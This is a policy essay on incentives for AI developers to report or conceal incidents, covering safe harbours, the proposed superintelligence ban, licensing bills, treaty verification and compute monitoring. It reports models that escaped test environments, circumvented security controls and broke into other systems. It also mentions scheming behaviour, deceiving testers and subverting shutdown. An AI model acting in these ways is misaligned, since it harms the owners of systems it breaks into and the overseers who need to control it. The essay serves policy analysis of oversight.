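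Defenders of the investigations can reply that voluntary disclosure was incomplete. The AI Office sent its formal requests because it considered the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. OpenAI admitted the missed warnings in a technical report published five weeks after its first statement, when state officials were already asking for its records. Investigators can also require answers on points a company would rather leave out. However, OpenAI had promised the technical report in July, before the subpoena, so the subpoena can't be why OpenAI produced it. The public also may not see what the companies are compelled to tell the AI Office.

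OpenAI and Anthropic kept disclosing incidents when the penalties became more likely, which is mildly reassuring. In September, after the Alabama subpoena, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Anthropic published its report on government websites in October. But these were mostly milder incidents, and companies under this much scrutiny may have feared that the details would leak. A stronger test would be whether a company discloses a serious breach that it discovers after the first large fine and that nobody outside has noticed. If the company successfully hid the breach, nobody outside would know there had been one to report.

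OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. A company that already discloses such incidents has a commercial reason to want this, because under voluntary reporting it gets bad publicity while a silent competitor looks safer. A legal duty would expose both to the same bad publicity. A single law might also settle what OpenAI now has to negotiate with several state attorneys general, but it would help only if companies obeyed it.

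### Outside assessors and employees

A company's decision to report an incident depends partly on who else knows about it. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine its models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Anthropic began arranging a review by METR, which would have access to all relevant records.

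The companies have since made such access more permanent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

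Assessors like these raise *p* more than an occasional inspection would, because they may see a near miss before it becomes an accident. They could also notice that a company has stopped searching its records. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these assessors are there by agreement, so they may hesitate to publish something that could cost them their access. A requested delay could also hold back a warning while other companies run the same kind of test. The arrangements are only weeks old, so there is no record of reported incidents to judge them by.

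Employees are the other people likely to know about an incident. In early October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) adds that the researchers expect their dismissal to make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

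Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. The effect on reporting could be the same either way, because employees who find a problem have to guess how the company will react. The three researchers' work on AI was legal, and none of them is accused of causing an accident. Fear of dismissal can therefore keep people quiet even in a field with no ban, much as fear for their reputations does in licensed pathogen laboratories.

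### A safe harbour for AI companies

Proposals to make reporting safer have so far focused on people outside AI companies. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith and disclose the flaws they find. GovAI's proposed registry of biological incidents would take reports from a wide range of users. Neither proposal would reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a break-in by its own model.

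Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, which makes the maximum European fine $600 million, and expects the full fine whether it reports a breach or an investigator finds it. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the expected fine for hiding the breach is $150 million. For reporting to be less expensive than hiding, a safe harbour would have to cut the fine for companies that report by more than three-quarters. These figures are invented, and they leave out lawsuits and lost customers.

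That discount would persuade a company to report a breach it already knew about, but it might not persuade the company to look for one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its records contain a breach, and a search would cost $10 million. If it doesn't look, its expected fine is 0.2 × 0.25 × $600 million, or $30 million. If it looks and reports what it finds, it pays $10 million for the search and has a one-in-five chance of paying the reduced fine. The search is worthwhile only if the reduced fine is below $100 million. The discount therefore has to be larger than it would be for a breach the company had already found, and larger again if regulators are lenient towards companies that didn't know about their breaches.

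Anonymity would do little to protect developers who report incidents, because so few companies build the most capable models. A safe harbour for AI would also have to cover accidents, which aviation's does not. Otherwise, a developer would lose its protection as soon as a model broke into someone else's systems.

Legislators could instead require developers to keep complete records of their tests and search them regularly, as tax law requires companies to keep accounts. Companies would then no longer benefit from not looking for breaches, and regulators could check whether a company had searched without first discovering a breach themselves. The burden would be heavier for some developers than others, though. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run a search on the scale of Anthropic's, which flagged 9.2 million records for closer review but did not find the January breach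 until August.

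## Proposals to pause, ban or license advanced AI

An AI company can now disclose a breach without admitting to forbidden work, but that could change for the most capable systems. Some proposals would ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and pause work that might lead to it. Others would allow development only under a licence. The choice between these approaches affects how many laboratories would keep working and what each would risk by reporting an accident.

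### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary of the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, or a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy either kind of system.

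The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced AI" here means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter (in effect, a licence) from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

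The ban also covers some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic, wrote in the magazine Reason in November that one clause forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

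Developers can't always predict whether a model will have these abilities, and often find out by testing it after training, when they already possess it. A company could therefore unexpectedly end up with a banned system, like a virologist whose altered virus turns out to spread more easily. Some companies may already have one. Reason points out that the sponsors, in their press release, described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list.

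People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"). The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason.

The sponsors' summary mentions no duty to report incidents, no amnesty and no protection for whistleblowers. It does say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The department could do this only for systems it knew about, so its effectiveness would depend heavily on whether developers who came forward also faced prosecution.

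Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the original bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support could help with enforcement, because a company that broke the ban would need employees who agreed with the ban to keep quiet.

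### A draft international agreement

A national ban can't stop work in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research likely to lead to superintelligence.

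The coalition would track the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. Manufacturers would have to build security features into new chips, and diverting chips from monitoring would be a violation. The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where someone suspects a breach. The researchers call these inspections "a critical function" of their agreement, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention does not give its members a right to them.

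Even so, they think states may struggle to detect a secret project. The coalition's technical body would not need a full intelligence service of its own, because governments would already have strong reasons to watch anyone capable of building superintelligence. The United States and China would also each verify the agreement independently, so neither would have to trust the coalition's findings. Whistleblowers would be another source of information, and fear of them might deter some violations.

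These provisions matter most if a government is the violator. A state that ran a secret AI programme would have the same reason as the Soviet Union to suppress reports of an accident, and a confidential reporting office there would be of little use. Other countries would have to learn of the accident through inspectors, spies or defectors.

Political support is limited. The week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be much narrower than the draft.

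### Licensing and compulsory testing

The closest thing to a separate licensing bill in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, or S. 2938. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and, according to LegisTrack, to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would start within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Senate had not debated the bill by June 2026.

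The programme would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". According to CongressDocket, these include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary could turn a system into a weapon, and "scheming behavior", as well as attempts at any of these. The definition therefore includes near misses, such as a model trying and failing to escape, that California's present reporting law would mostly leave out.

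Government testers might find some of these problems before a developer had to decide whether to report them. But the bill defines advanced systems as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. A model between the two thresholds would be subject to the pause but not the testing.

A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme and develop certification procedures and licensing requirements. The foundation objects that established companies might cope with the cost, but start-ups would suffer and American products would fall behind those of less regulated countries. High costs could also reduce reporting, since a small company that couldn't afford a licence and worked without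 one would have to hide its accidents.

Some critics of the ban want a licence with a much higher standard. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban but accepts that a pause lasting years may be necessary. He recommends a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Under Aguirre's rule, developers could build more powerful general systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they could control them. The licence would work like a ban until a developer met that standard.

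### Would a pause push research underground?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. In outline, it has five steps:

1. A realistic pause would bind only some countries.
2. Researchers who worried least about safety would be the most likely to join laboratories elsewhere, and the governments there would invest heavily to get ahead.
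3. Some laboratories in the pausing countries would continue illegally and would presumably take less care than legal ones.
4. Chips would become cheaper, making the pause harder to enforce every year.
5. Safety researchers who obeyed the law would have to make do with older and weaker models.

Belrose concluded that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Little of the argument concerns accident reports, but its third step implies that some accidents would happen in laboratories with a strong reason to hide them.

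Supporters of a halt reply that they are asking for a global agreement, so the first step misdescribes the proposal. This is a good defense of the draft treaty, but a weaker one of the Sanders-Casar bill, which would start the American pause immediately while directing the government to seek international agreements. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without a deal abroad. Marcus calls a permanent unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". The bill's sponsors also propose export controls, which could slow developers in other countries but probably wouldn't stop a government determined to catch up.

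Another objection to the third step is that the most advanced AI needs huge computing sites, which are hard to hide. An illegal frontier AI laboratory would need thousands of scarce chips, a large power supply and staff with rare skills, whereas a biologist can work in a rented room. Most AI developers would probably stop, at least at first.

But so few companies work at the frontier that even one or two illegal laboratories could matter. With the invented accident rates from the first section, ten legal developers would have a total of 0.04 hidden accidents a year. After a ban, one secret laboratory would have 0.038 a year, and two would have 0.076. Belrose's argument could therefore be right about hidden accidents even if eight of the ten developers obeyed the law.

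### What inspectors could detect

Large training runs are the easiest to find. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. They would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. The leading developers' training runs are now much larger.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes building compliance checks into AI chips, such as a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity. It concludes that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable problems in verifying limits on very large training runs would resemble ones that nuclear inspectors have already solved. The preparation includes setting up an incomplete system early that governments can easily improve.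 The conclusion depends on governments requiring the built-in checks and accounting for older chips that lack them.

A training run of 10²³ operations would need only about 100 H100 chips for a month, and many ordinary businesses have legitimate uses for that much computing. Inspectors checking for runs this small would have to examine many more sites, most of them harmless. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a threshold that captures every dangerous system today may miss some later. Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would place more harmless work under supervision.

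*Research on algorithms.* Research on algorithms would be the hardest to detect, and a ban on self-improving AI would have to cover it. A better training method may begin as an idea, some code and a series of small experiments. AI increasingly does part of this work. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. An inspector who saw that a company's chips were running a coding assistant could not easily tell whether the assistant was writing accounting software or designing the model that would replace it.

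*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* acknowledges that chip-based methods can't address every important risk from AI. Inspectors would depend mainly on people and documents to learn about research on algorithms. That makes whistleblowers more important for a ban on self-improvement than for a limit on the size of training runs.

The chance of discovering an accident, *p*, could also be low even at a site that everyone knows about. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not that a model there broke out of its test environment.

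### A model that crosses the line by accident

Suppose a company with a valid charter trains a model and unexpectedly finds, during safety tests, that it can automate much of AI research. Nobody outside the company has noticed. In the reporting model, the company reports the finding if *r* − *b* is less than *p* × *f*.

In the table, losing the model counts as a loss of 20 for the company, and the full criminal punishment as a loss of 200. Under the ban, the company gets no formal reduction in punishment for reporting, but there is only a one-in-four chance that prosecutors will charge it if it reports. Under the licence, a safe harbour removes the punishment if the company reports, and the company can keep the model after a delay to fix the problem with help from government testers.

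| | Ban without a safe harbour | Licence with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the model, or delay | 20 | 5 |
| Expected punishment after reporting | 50 | 0 |
| Value of help (*b*) | 0 | 2 |
| Net cost of reporting (*r* − *b*) | 70 | 3 |
| Cost if the authorities find out (*f*) | 220 | 100 |
| Chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper | More than 32% | More than 3% |

If the real chance of discovery were 20%, the company would report under the licence and stay silent under the ban.

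These numbers are guesses. The bill sets the maximum sentences, but nobody knows how often prosecutors would seek them, how much a company would value its model, or how likely discovery would be. The guess about prosecution matters most. If prosecutors never charged a company that reported, the threshold under the ban would fall from 32% to 9%. If they always charged one, a company would never do better by reporting. If a licence required the company to destroy the model, the threshold under the licence would rise from 3% to 18%. So a ban with a reliable safe harbour could produce more reports than a strict licence.

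The company could also delete the model and tell nobody. It would lose 20 for certain, but the chance of discovery might fall to 5%. Its expected loss would then be 20 + 0.05 × 200, or 30, compared with 44 for secretly keeping the model and 70 for reporting.

If a developer deleted a dangerous model without reporting it, supporters of a ban could fairly count that as a partial success, because the model would no longer exist. But other developers would not learn which training method had produced it, and one of them might repeat the mistake. In 1977, the San Francisco insulin team similarly destroyed its unauthorised bacteria and avoided a formal report.

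Under a ban, a company's legal position would presumably worsen the longer it waited to report a surprising test result. It might not have been reckless when it trained the model, but once it knew the result, it would knowingly possess a banned system. If staff spent two weeks arguing about whether the result was real, they might decide it was too late to report it. A fixed period for investigating surprising results, during which possession was not an offence, would reduce this problem.

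### Rules that could reduce concealment

Lawmakers could have accident reports go to a technical body rather than to the agency that prosecutes, as American aviation does by sending pilots' reports to NASA. That body could then warn other laboratories without handing the report to prosecutors. One objection is that serious accidents need investigation. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports from AI companies have been insufficient and wants compulsory reporting backed by a power to investigate. Lawmakers could compromise by letting prosecutors use evidence they found independently but not the report itself, although companies would then dispute where each piece of evidence came from. The technical body would also need its own power to order a shutdown, because there might not be time to involve another agency if a model were dangerous.

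Incident reports can also cross borders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its models' escape, and that the AI Act allows European regulators to share such information with their American counterparts. If the United States made the underlying work a crime, a company might hesitate to report an incident to the EU because the report could reach American prosecutors. A US safe harbour would therefore have to cover reports that arrive from abroad.

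An amnesty would be most useful on the first day of a ban. If the sponsors are right about what today's models can do, the leading developers would immediately possess banned systems and have a reason to play down the systems' abilities. The law could instead give developers a few months to declare these systems and let the new department supervise the changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. When it took effect in 1997, its members had 30 days to declare their stocks and then several years to destroy them under inspection.

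The objection is that an amnesty rewards violators. Companies that had raced ahead would keep their profits and expertise, while more cautious rivals would get nothing for holding back. Developers who expected an amnesty might also hurry to finish dangerous systems before the deadline. Lawmakers could limit this by covering only systems that existed when they announced the bill, and by withdrawing protection from anyone who made an incomplete declaration. Even then, some developers would leave things out of their declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors later found that it had not declared its whole programme.

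Lawmakers could also raise the penalties for hiding an accident, but a company that already faces dissolution for possessing a banned model can't be given a heavier one. The law would have to punish accidental possession less severely to leave room for a heavier penalty for concealment, and Sanders and Casar might reply that the threat of dissolution would stop companies from taking the risk at all. As Sanchirico pointed out, heavier penalties for concealment also encourage people to hide the cover-up.

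Whistleblowers need protection under either system. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report dangers from advanced AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill has not become law.

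These remedies suit employees of legal companies. An employee of a banned laboratory might be guilty of the same offence as the managers, and getting the job back would help little if the government dissolves the employer. Such a person would need immunity from prosecution, and perhaps a reward. But immunity could let someone who helped build a dangerous system escape punishment by reporting it first. Managers might also tell fewer people about problems if any of them could become a protected informant, which would make accidents harder to prevent.

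Finally, the law could allow safety research at approved sites under inspection. To find out whether a model can deceive its testers or break into computers, someone has to possess the model and test it. A ban on possessing any system with those abilities could make the test a crime or give developers a reason not to run it.

Critics might argue that violators would use the exemption as cover, just as Soviet officials could use vaccine research as cover at Sverdlovsk. Inspections and legal limits on what an approved laboratory may build would reduce this risk. But some experiments make a system more dangerous to study the danger, and no definition will separate these neatly from ordinary development.

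### Secret laboratories or licensed ones

The main objection to licensing is that it lets dangerous work continue. In the earlier example of ten developers, with the same invented rates, all ten continue under a licence and have 0.2 accidents a year, of which 0.04 are hidden. Under a ban that leaves two secret laboratories, there are 0.08 accidents a year, of which 0.076 are hidden. The ban prevents 60% of the accidents but nearly doubles the number that are hidden.

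At these rates, licensing does less total harm only if a hidden accident is more than about 4.3 times as damaging as a reported one. If three secret laboratories survived, that threshold would fall to about 2.1. If only one did, the ban would do less harm no matter how much more damaging hidden accidents were. These calculations leave out developers who moved abroad, who would weaken the case for a national ban if they kept working.

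The multiple depends on what kind of accident people fear. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, an early warning lets the victim change its passwords and look for stolen data, so hiding the breach could make it many times worse. Many supporters of a ban worry more about a system that takes control before anyone can respond. A prompt report would not help in that case, so the multiple would be close to one. Licensing would then have to cut each developer's chance of an accident from 2% a year to 0.8% to keep the total number of accidents as low as under the ban.
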